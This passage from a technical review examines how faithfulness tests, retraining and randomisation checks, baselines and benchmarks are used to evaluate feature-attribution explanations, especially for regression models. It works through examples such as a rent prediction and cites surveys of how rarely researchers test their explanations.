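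*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, which come from research on text, test a single set $S$ of supposedly important features. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the definitions:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_S),$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input without the features in $S$, and $x_S$ is the input with only those features. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model needs the features in $S$, and a low sufficiency score, because they are almost enough on their own. If $S$ contains only $a$, comprehensiveness is $10 - 4 = 6$ and sufficiency is $10 - 6 = 4$.

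These four tests use only the order of the scores or the identity of the top features. *Infidelity* also uses the amounts. It changes the input by random amounts $I_i$ and compares the change in the prediction with the change that the scores $R_i$ imply:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i R_i I_i - \big[f(x) - f(x-I)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

Lower infidelity is better. Like the noise test in XAI-Bench, infidelity treats the scores as slopes. Suppose $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, and each change sets one of them to zero. The true contributions of 6 and 4 then imply drops of $6 \times 3 = 18$ and $4 \times 2 = 8$, but the prediction drops by only 6 and 4. These contributions have an infidelity of $(12^2 + 4^2)/2 = 80$, while scores of 2 and 2 would get a perfect 0. To test contributions this way, one must first divide each by the feature's distance from the baseline.

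### Retraining the model

Removing features produces inputs that the model never saw in training, so a bad prediction may be due to the strange input rather than the missing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, an image network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images.

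*Remove and retrain* (ROAR) computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels in each image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The better the attributions, the more the accuracy should fall. The ROAR experiments compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three large datasets, with five networks trained for each setting. The gradient and integrated gradients were no better than random scores. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants of SmoothGrad, did much better. For regression, one could measure the new model's prediction error instead of its accuracy.

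Retraining means that the test no longer examines the model that someone wants to explain. The network in the earlier example learned $2a + c^2$ because $c$ always equalled $b$. If a method correctly credits $c$, ROAR removes $c$, the new network learns to use $b$ instead, and the error doesn't rise, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone, and they remove features in stages partly to detect this.

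Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data has a related problem. Only 4 of its 16 features carry information about the label, and ROAR correctly showed no loss of accuracy until the other 12 were gone. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which Hooker and colleagues take as a failure of the ordinary deletion test. But those 12 features contain noise that also affects the informative ones, so the original model could use them as suppressor variables. Removing them would then damage that model's predictions, and the ordinary test may have been right to show a loss of accuracy.

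ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the heatmaps before the test. Blurring a finished heatmap cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurred heatmaps remove whole patches of an image, which are harder to reconstruct from their surroundings than scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left the retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%, although neither choice of pixels used any information about the model.

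### Randomising the model

Randomisation checks alter the model and keep the input fixed. In the version that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, the tester computes a heatmap, then replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers layer by layer and recomputes the heatmap after each layer. Another version trains a network on random labels, so it cannot learn anything real about the classes. If the heatmap hardly changes, it depends on the image and not on what the network learned. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a common variant that adds random noise to the layers.

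These checks work for regression without adaptation, since they only require the explanation to change. An edge detector fails them, although edge detectors did well in some of the planted-shape benchmarks. But passing proves little, because incorrect explanations can pass too. Input times gradient depends on the weights, so it would pass on a network that computes $2a + b^2$, even though it assigns 8 to $b$ instead of 4. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, left randomisation out of a comparison on 32 datasets because they consider it more useful for deep networks.

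### A deletion test on a rent prediction

If a classifier predicts "cat", removing the evidence an explanation identifies should make "cat" less likely, so a drop in that probability counts in the explanation's favour. When a model predicts rent, removing evidence can move the prediction up or down, so a drop alone doesn't support the explanation.

Suppose a linear model predicts a rent of 1,000 dollars for the average flat and 1,200 for a particular one. Its size adds 600 dollars, a noisy road subtracts 500, and a balcony adds 100. The tester removes a feature by setting it to the average flat's value.

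| Order of removal | Prediction after one removal | After two | After three | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, balcony, road | 600 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| Size, road, balcony | 600 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Road, size, balcony | 1,700 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 3,800 |

The road matters five times as much as the balcony, but the order that removes the road last gets the best score. The test therefore rewards the wrong ranking for someone who wants to know which features matter most, although that ranking is reasonable for finding only what raised the rent. The test is even less suitable for an unusually cheap flat, because the best-scoring order puts the reasons for the low rent last.

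*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a software library for testing explanations of tabular models, changes the tests for regression to address this problem. It ranks features by the absolute value of their attributions, and in most of the tests it also takes the absolute value of the change in the prediction. The paper's example is a model that predicts diamond prices. When features were ranked by signed attribution, removing the most positive ones first changed the prediction a lot, removing those in the middle hardly changed it, and removing the most negative ones at the end changed it a lot again. With absolute values, the largest changes came first, as expected of a good ranking.

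Most obviously, such a test ignores the sign, so an explanation in which the noisy road *raised* the rent by 500 dollars gets the same score as the correct one. The test could not have detected the error that the climate benchmark exposed in LRP's positive-only rule, which gave the Atlantic the wrong sign.

Absolute values also don't solve the ranking problem when features cancel each other out. Removing the size and the road, the two most important features, changes the rent by only 100 dollars. Removing the size and the balcony changes it by 700, so the worse selection has the higher comprehensiveness.

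The effect on *faithfulness correlation*, another test in the library, can be worse. This test removes random groups of features and correlates the change in the prediction with the sum of the group's attributions. The correct signed attributions for the flat score a perfect 1 because the model is linear. With absolute values and groups of two, the numbers are as follows:

| Features removed | Sum of absolute attributions | Absolute change in rent |
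|---|---|---|
| Size and road | 1,100 | 100 |
| Size and balcony | 700 | 700 |
| Road and balcony | 600 | 400 |

The correlation is −0.76, although every attribution is exactly right. The problem disappears if each group contains one feature, and the library's default group size, 20% of the features, keeps groups small in small tables. In larger tables, groups will often contain features whose effects cancel. Keeping the signs would have been better for this test, since it compares two signed amounts and the comparison doesn't depend on which direction is good.

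Another option is to remove the most important inputs and measure how quickly the output moves away from where it should be. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) does this with the time points in sales forecasts. Over 30 series, removing points in order of attribution worsened the forecast clearly faster than removing them at random, with an average gap of 0.217. The average gap for restoring points was 0.271, but it varied much more between series. This is good evidence that the ranking contains information about the model, but it doesn't show that any single attribution has the right size.

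### The case for testing against the model

The best argument for these tests is that they apply to the model people actually use. A benchmark shows how a method performs on artificial sea temperatures or invented properties of molecules, and the result may not carry over to house prices. A deletion test needs only the model, some inputs and a baseline. Sithakoul and colleagues could therefore compare methods on about 50 real datasets, many of them for regression, which is far more than any collection of ground-truth benchmarks offers.

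The tests that leave the model unchanged also avoid the dispute over data-level and model-level ground truth. If a network computes $2a + c^2$, changing $c$ changes the prediction and changing $b$ doesn't, whatever function generated the data. A method that credits $c$ will rightly score well. The measured change is a fact about the model, so an explanation that contradicts it is wrong or answers a different question.

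This makes the tests good at exposing bad explanations, especially when the tester includes random scores as a control, but they are much weaker evidence that an explanation is right. The deletion score of $2a + b^2$ is the same for attributions of 6 and 4 as for attributions of 60 and 1. The best of six methods in a comparison may also be only the least bad. Researchers have started to build methods that optimise the scores directly. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) does this with the insertion curve to examine what a high score leaves open, and notes that the score does not constrain the computation inside the network. A high score shows that the selected pixels are enough to produce the output along one particular sequence of altered images.

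### Scores that depend on the baseline

That sequence depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using 14,000 explanations and 11 replacements, or baselines, including black, the average colour, random noise, blurring and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable baseline.

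The ranking by insertion score was much more stable, but for a bad reason: about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data, as measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. An insertion test starts with an image that contains only the baseline, so it rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data. In the deletion test, most of the score came from fairly normal images. Some researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable measure, but Picard and colleagues found that this ranking also changed with the baseline. For this reason, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses the combined score with two kinds of replacement.

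Even for a linear model, the best ranking depends on the baseline. Replacing features with zero tests their contributions, and Picard and colleagues prove that the best ranking is then by weight times value, which is what input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion return. Adding random noise instead tests the model's sensitivity to each feature, so only the weights matter and the relevant ranking is the gradient's. In the investor's model $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, setting the 100,000 dollars in $x_1$ to zero changes the prediction far more than setting $x_2$ to zero, but adding half a dollar to each feature changes it by 0.53 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$.

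The proof contains a mistake about the direction of a change, which is easy to get wrong. The noise is always positive, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and the gradient's ranking then gives the highest deletion score, not the lowest. For a model like the investor's, the gradient scores best only if the test measures the absolute size of the change. The conclusion that the two baselines reward different things still holds.

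Tabular data has the same problem. If a tester changes a large flat's floor area to the average but keeps its five bedrooms, the result is a flat that hardly exists. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) replaced features with random numbers from a normal distribution and found that SHAP and MAPLE had worse average insertion scores than random rankings. This isn't enough to conclude that SHAP is worse than guessing, because SHAP explains the prediction relative to its own background data, and the test used different replacement values.

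Sithakoul and colleagues use zero as the baseline because a network given that baseline tends to output a value near zero. Such an output may be neutral for some models, but they scaled diamond prices to lie between 0 and 1, so an output of zero is the price of the cheapest diamond in the data.

There is no obvious way to choose a good baseline. Picard and colleagues found that the replacements that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. Filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator can also fail. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose computing a blank image for each network that produces no activity in the layer before the output. This removed more information while keeping the images closer to the training data. In a regression network, such an input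 would produce the constant term of the last layer, say 870 dollars. The test would then concern the difference between the prediction and that constant, which nobody chose as a reference value.

### Three criteria and three winners

Agreeing on a baseline isn't enough either. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features, each on or off, whose output is 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations using infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with the two highest-scoring features as the selected set.

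| Attributions | Selected features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation comes first on each of the three criteria. They disagree because the features interact, not because of measurement error. Removing a feature from a complete input changes the output by a different amount than adding it to a nearly empty one. For example, feature 1 has the largest effect on its own, but features 1 and 2 without the others produce an output of only 1. If the model were additive, the exact contributions would come first, or tie for first, on all three criteria.

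The same thing happens on real data. These are the results of Sithakoul and colleagues for a neural network that predicts diamond prices.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.884 | 0.110 | 0.068 | 0.102 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.838 | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
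| DeepLIFT | 0.784 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.107 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.773 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.728 | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.101 |
| Gradient | 0.302 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.098 |

The gradient is the worst method on three criteria and the best on infidelity. Its lead on infidelity is within the variation between runs, but for neural networks it also ranked first on that criterion in 45% of cases across the datasets. This probably reflects the criterion more than the quality of the method, since infidelity treats scores as slopes.

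Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is not enough to judge an explanation. An explanation has to describe the model accurately, but a list of scores can be read as a description in several ways, and each criterion assumes a different one. The choice of criterion should therefore depend on what the explanation is for. They discuss the notices in which American lenders must state the main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name the late payments and the applications. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the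 applicant's file were wrong about one of the interacting factors, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this case but fail for a penalty that applies when *either* of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues restrict their analysis to outputs with a clear direction, such as the probability of the predicted class. They remark that regression would also require deciding "which changes in the output count in favor of the explanation". For the flat, this means deciding whether a good explanation identifies what raised the rent, what lowered it, or what moved it in either direction. The decision affects deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Infidelity and the signed version of faithfulness correlation do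 not need it, because they compare predicted changes with observed ones.

### Shapley values as a stand-in for the truth

Exact Shapley values can be used to check amounts as well as rankings, if one accepts them as the reference. Letzgus and colleagues used them this way to test their adaptations of LRP on five small datasets: the maximum of eight numbers, a linear function, a standard nonlinear test function, the progress of diabetes in 442 patients, and 506 house values in Boston. They measured the average squared difference between each method's attributions and the Shapley values, then divided it by the error of random attributions with the correct sum, so a result of 1 means the method did no better than chance.

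This measure is demanding because it penalises both wrong signs and wrong sizes. The paper's preferred method, which rewrites the last layers of the network, had errors between 0.12 and 0.61. Subtracting an equal share of the reference value from every attribution did very badly, with an error of 47 in one case. Rescaling the attributions did much better, but its error on the Boston data with a high reference value was 0.83, not far from chance.

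The Shapley values used as the reference also depend on choices. As in the auction example, Letzgus and colleagues set every output below the reference value to zero, which creates an interaction even in a linear model. Suppose two features contribute 700 and 500 to a prediction of 1,200, and the reference value is 1,000. Neither feature alone reaches 1,000, so only the two together produce the extra 200, and their Shapley values are 100 each. Rescaling the original contributions instead gives about 117 and 83. The comparison counts this difference as an error, although nothing in the linear model makes the equal split more correct.

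The test is also circular, because a method that computes Shapley values exactly gets a perfect score by definition. The removal tests are circular too, though less so. Shapley values average the effects of replacing features with a baseline, and comprehensiveness, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation measure such effects. It is therefore unsurprising that Shapley sampling came first on these criteria for most of the neural networks that Sithakoul and colleagues tested. Sarpong and Commey point out an extreme case in which some researchers use conservation itself as a test of faithfulness, which any method that guarantees conservation passes trivially.

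Exact Shapley values are practical only for small numbers of features, so the check is possible only where a faster method is least needed. The errors measured on the small datasets may not apply to the age-estimation network, which takes 200 by 200 pixel photographs.

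## How explanations are judged in practice

Researchers publish many explanations without running any of these tests. Typically, a scientist trains a model, computes heatmaps for a few predictions and accepts them if they match what she already knows. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and called this anecdotal evidence.

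### Judging a heatmap by its looks

Accepting a heatmap because it looks right confuses plausibility with faithfulness. For example, a climate scientist may expect the heatmap for a network that predicts rainfall to highlight El Niño, but a heatmap that does so doesn't necessarily show what the network used.

| What the network relies on | Explanation | Possible heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| El Niño | Faithful | Highlights El Niño |
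| An accidental pattern elsewhere | Unfaithful | Highlights El Niño |
| El Niño | Unfaithful | Looks odd |
| An accidental pattern elsewhere | Faithful | Looks odd |

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, present the same four cases for an image classifier. They conclude that judging an explanation by its appearance gives the right answer in only one case, where both the model and the explanation are sound. The scientist trusts a flawed network if an unfaithful explanation happens to highlight El Niño. She may also blame the attribution method and miss the network's flaw when a faithful explanation reveals an accidental pattern.

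Leavitt and Morcos, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, object that researchers too often assume their explanations are faithful. They want hypotheses about explanations that are specific enough to be proved false. For example, anyone with the network can check the claim that returning a particular patch of sea to its usual temperature lowers the predicted rainfall by 2 millimetres, whereas "the heatmap looks reasonable" is too vague to test.

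Authors also choose which heatmaps to print. Suppose each heatmap has a one in ten chance of looking right. An author with 100 heatmaps can expect about ten good ones, which is more than enough for a figure. If she picked four at random, the chance that all of them looked right would be 1 in 10,000. A few good examples are therefore weak evidence unless the author says how she chose them. *AGOP-IxG* handles this better than most by showing the same three randomly selected cases for each of its datasets.

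Having more people judge an explanation doesn't make their judgments reliable. Dembinsky and colleagues cite studies in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and the participants' cultural background. Other studies found that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

### How often researchers test their explanations

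In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) found that 81% of papers describing machine-learning applications as explainable did not evaluate the explanations, even counting any scientific experiment, such as a case study, as an evaluation. Islam and colleagues cite the finding as 81% of papers not evaluating the "quantitative quality" of the explanations, which is a weaker claim.

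Mainali and Weber searched the Scopus database for papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem and mentioned SHAP or LIME. The search returned 487 papers. They kept those with open access and removed surveys, tutorials and papers that did not use an explanation method, which left 187. Of these, 152 did not evaluate their explanations.

| Explanation method | Papers | Papers that evaluated it |
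|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 102 | 10 (10%) |
| LIME | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Several methods | 19 | 6 (32%) |
| A new method | 49 | 16 (33%) |

Papers that took SHAP from a software library were the least likely to test it. Six of the 35 evaluations only compared methods with one another, which can't show that any method is right. The count is also limited because one person read and classified the papers, papers behind a paywall are missing, and there is no separate figure for regression.

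Nauta and colleagues found much more testing in 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation. This is compatible with the 81%, since people who propose a new method have to persuade reviewers that it works, while people who apply an existing one can rely on its reputation.

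A quantitative evaluation can still measure plausibility. Among the papers that evaluated explanations quantitatively, 73 measured only one property, often agreement with prior knowledge. In a slightly larger set of 361 papers, Nauta and colleagues list about 60 that compared explanations with what experts or annotators expected, and only 18 that used synthetic data with a known answer.

User studies are rarer. Of the 312 papers, 22% included one, and roughly 5% included one with experts in the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives the much lower figure in its title for the literature as a whole. User studies can show whether people understand an explanation and find it useful, but they are a poor test of faithfulness because users can't see what the model computes.

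Dembinsky and colleagues screened 866 papers in full and found 362 that proposed a way to evaluate explanations automatically. They sorted the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 papers, compares explanations with a dataset that supplies the correct answer. The second largest, with 75 papers, consists of tests that remove or alter features in order of importance.

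These numbers count proposed metrics and don't measure how often anyone uses them. The group of 119 also mixes synthetic data with human annotations, such as outlines of objects, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that annotations tend to reward explanations that look plausible. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for what counts as a good explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several metrics, prioritizing faithfulness, and including random explanations as a control.

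### When two methods disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same prediction and then have to decide which to trust. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree.

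The interviewees looked mainly at which features came out on top, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures of agreement. The flat from the deletion test shows how some of them work. Its correct attributions are 600 dollars for size, −500 for the noisy road and 100 for the balcony. Suppose another method returns 400 for size, −50 for the road and −150 for the balcony. Both sets add up to 200. For the top three features, the measures are:

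- **Feature agreement**, the share of top features that the methods have in common: 3/3.
- **Rank agreement**, the share that also have the same rank: 1/3, because only size does.
- **Sign agreement**, the share with the same sign: 2/3, because the balcony differs.

By design, none of the measures compares attribution amounts. All but one of the interviewees said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the prediction. In regression, however, some pairs of methods can be compared directly. SHAP and integrated gradients divide the same total among the features when they use the same baseline, so a difference in their amounts is a real disagreement.

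Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs, all with classifiers. On the articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so some of the disagreement practitioners see is between methods that measure different things.

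Sarpong and Commey agree, and trace many disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see, such as the baseline or what it means for a feature to be absent. They argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense until someone has stated those assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Using the checklist would settle disagreements over definitions, but it wouldn't reveal when a method fails to compute what it is supposed to, as KernelSHAP did on some of the hand-built networks.

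To see how people choose between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 participants, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for a model that predicted whether criminal defendants were at high risk of reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option and input times gradient 7% of the time. They mostly justified their choices by the theory behind a method or how recent it was (33%), by how well the explanation matched their intuition (32%), or by the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

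The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. It is based on the 14 participants who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules (such as a favourite algorithm), five had no answer, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the result fits the low rate of testing in the larger surveys.

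Some researchers treat agreement between methods as confirmation. *AGOP-IxG* calls this circular because it rewards methods for resembling one another. The objection is strongest for closely related methods, such as input times gradient and the standard form of LRP. Agreement between methods that work differently is stronger evidence, although they can still share a bad baseline.

### Expert judgement in Earth science

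Higgs and colleagues reviewed how Earth scientists explain regression models, alongside their experiment with the Lorenz equations. They found that most attribution studies rely on an "expert-in-the-loop" to separate physical signals from artefacts of the method. They describe selected studies without counting them, so the review doesn't show how large that majority is. The studies they describe check explanations in several ways.

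| What the model predicts | Explanation method | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily river flow | LRP | Whether rainfall received the importance they expected |
| Movement of Arctic sea ice | LRP | Whether the heatmaps matched known causes such as wind |
| Fine-particle air pollution | LRP | Retraining on the most important inputs |
| Global temperature, from rainfall maps | Occlusion | Agreement with SHAP and integrated gradients |
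| Strength of the storm Xynthia | Gradient | Comparison with a physics-based weather model |

The air pollution study found that a few inputs received about 80% of the attribution and a model retrained on these inputs alone predicted about as well. This shows that the inputs were sufficient, but not that the attributions were right, since the retained inputs may carry the same information as the discarded ones.

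The storm study could check its gradients against an independent reference. Weather services can calculate how a small change in today's weather would alter a physics-based forecast, which is the same quantity as the gradient of a neural network. For Xynthia, both calculations identified the same narrow band of moist air as the main cause of the storm's growth. But this comparison checks sensitivity, and Higgs and colleagues know of no comparable reference for attributions in realistic weather models.

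Expert judgement is easy to defend where physics rules something out. If a six-hour rain forecast for Dublin depends strongly on today's humidity in Tokyo, an expert can reject the model's reasoning without knowing the correct contribution of any grid cell, because no known process could carry the effect that far in time. Higgs and colleagues describe how Tian and colleagues examined the machine-learning weather model GraphCast in 2026. Its forecasts were too sensitive to conditions at the target location, lacked the expected dependence on conditions upstream, and overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold. Because the gradients were numerically exact, these errors came from the model.

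Experts can also tell when an automatic test is unsuitable. One common test penalises explanations that change a lot after a small change in the input. Higgs and colleagues point out that near a tipping point, small changes in the climate have large effects, so an unstable explanation may be the correct one.

Most heatmaps, though, contain nothing impossible. If a network attributes half a degree of warming to the North Pacific when the right amount is a quarter of a degree, the map still looks reasonable. Experts also favour explanations that match what they already believe, which is a problem when the goal is to find something new. Higgs and colleagues praise a study of monsoon storms for suggesting new mechanisms of storm growth, but prior knowledge cannot confirm a mechanism that nobody knew about. An expert's objection is therefore more informative than her approval, but it doesn't show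 whether the model or the explanation is wrong. She can often find out by changing the input and checking how the prediction changes, as Rasmussen and colleagues did when they replaced a chlorine atom with hydrogen.

### Are regression benchmarks really scarce?

One reason so many researchers rely on judgement could be that they have no benchmark. The table lists attribution benchmarks by year. A "relative" score compares proportions or patterns, so it ignores the overall scale. An "in units" score measures errors in the unit of the output.

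| Benchmark | Year | Output | Source of the ground truth | Sign scored | Size scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | 2019 | Class | Objects pasted into scenes | No | No |
| CLEVR-XAI | 2020 | Class | Objects that a question asks about | No | No |
| Crippen logP | 2020 | Number | Published table of atom contributions | Yes | Relative |
| Focus mosaics | 2021 | Class | Position of the target pictures | No | No |
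| Altered images of Zhou and colleagues | 2021 | Class | Altered region, with random labels | No | Lower bound |
| Sea temperature maps | 2021 | Number | Additive function | Yes | Relative |
| XAI-Bench | 2021 | Number | Exact Shapley values of the model | Yes | Relative |
| Molecules of Matveieva and Polishchuk | 2021 | Number or class | Rules for counting atoms and groups | Yes | In units |
| Circles and squares | 2022 | Class | Pixels worth +1 or −1 | Yes | Relative |
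| XAI-TRIS | 2023 | Class | Planted shapes | No | No |
| AIXI-Shape and AIXI-Color | 2023 | Number | Fixed weights for counted objects | No | Relative |
| *XAI-Units* | 2025 | Number or class | Networks with weights set by hand | Yes | In units |
| Synthetic flights of Islam and colleagues | 2025 | Number | Another attribution method | Not separately | Ranking |
| Tasks in *AGOP-IxG* | 2026 | Class | Known score functions | No | Ranking |
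| FunnyBirds, as extended by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | 2026 | Class | Effect of changing parts or features | No | Relative |
| Functions of Oh | 2026 | Number | Known interactions | No | No |
| Lorenz-63 | 2026 | Number | Equations of motion | Yes | Relative |

Nine of the 17 benchmarks have a numerical output. The list was compiled with regression in mind, so it over-represents regression and is a poor guide to the proportion in the literature as a whole. But it does include four regression benchmarks that existed by the end of 2021. "Very rare" was a fair description when Mamalakis and colleagues wrote their paper, since the other three appeared at about the same time as theirs. That description is harder to defend for 2025, when Islam and colleagues repeated the complaint.

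A narrower version of the claim is true. Only two of the benchmarks measure errors in the unit of the output, which someone explaining a price or a temperature needs. One uses invented properties of molecules, and the other uses networks that would not be used in practice. The benchmarks with realistic inputs and outputs mostly check the pattern of the attributions rather than their size.

Researchers also seldom use each other's benchmarks, and they often change the ones they do use. Rasmussen and colleagues changed the training target and the score when they used the Crippen table, and Hammer and colleagues ran XAI-Bench on a different network.

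Part of the reason is that the benchmarks are hard to find. They come from climate science, chemistry, aviation and machine learning, whose researchers publish in different places. Dembinsky and colleagues had the same difficulty finding evaluation metrics in general. Researchers usually introduce a metric in a paper about a new explanation method and have no common vocabulary for describing it, so a keyword search misses most metrics. The team's initial database search found only 6 of the 362 papers they eventually included, so they had to follow chains of citations instead.

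### A new test for every paper

Researchers built their own tests for several 2026 papers, including those of Oh, Shanklin and colleagues, and Higgs and colleagues. *AGOP-IxG* presents its three tasks as filling a gap in benchmarks for tabular data. A few months later, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues described their test as the first faithful ground truth for explaining single predictions from tabular data. XAI-Bench had supplied exact Shapley values for single predictions in 2021, although it is debatable whether they count as ground truth.

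Each design suits its own research question, but the results are hard to combine. The table compares three common methods on three of the tabular tests. The first two rows give the rank correlation with the reference, and the last gives similarity, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Reference | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGOP-IxG*, linear | Weight times distance from the average | 0.56 | 0.64 | **0.70** |
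| *AGOP-IxG*, interactions | Slope times distance from the average | 0.43 | **0.47** | 0.23 |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, tables | Effect of lowering a feature by 0.01 | **0.64** | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Each of the three methods wins one test, so someone who read only one of the papers could recommend any of the three, depending on the paper. The tests differ in their functions, networks, references and scores, so it is impossible to tell which difference is responsible for the different winners.

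The reference can also favour the method that a paper proposes. The new method in *AGOP-IxG* is input times gradient with a filter that removes directions in which the model's output rarely varies. In the test with interactions, the reference is input times gradient too, applied to the true function. One of the functions is

$$s = x_0x_1 + x_2.$$

With a baseline of zero and the input $(1, 1, 0.8)$, the reference scores are 1 for $x_0$ and $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$, which ranks $x_2$ last. The exact Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which rank $x_2$ first. The benchmark would therefore penalise SHAP for computing Shapley values correctly. The new method's lead over SHAP on this test, 0.53 to 0.47, may be partly due to the choice of reference.

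*AGOP-IxG* also measures how much attribution goes to features that have no effect on the true function. This looks like a fairer comparison, because such features should get zero under any of these definitions. On the same test, the new method gave them 40% of the attribution and SHAP 50%. But the network fitted its training data perfectly, including labels to which the author had deliberately added noise, and was right on only 84% of the test data. To fit those labels, it probably learned to use the irrelevant features. If so, some of the attribution that the benchmark counts as error describes the network correctly, and the filter may be removing it.
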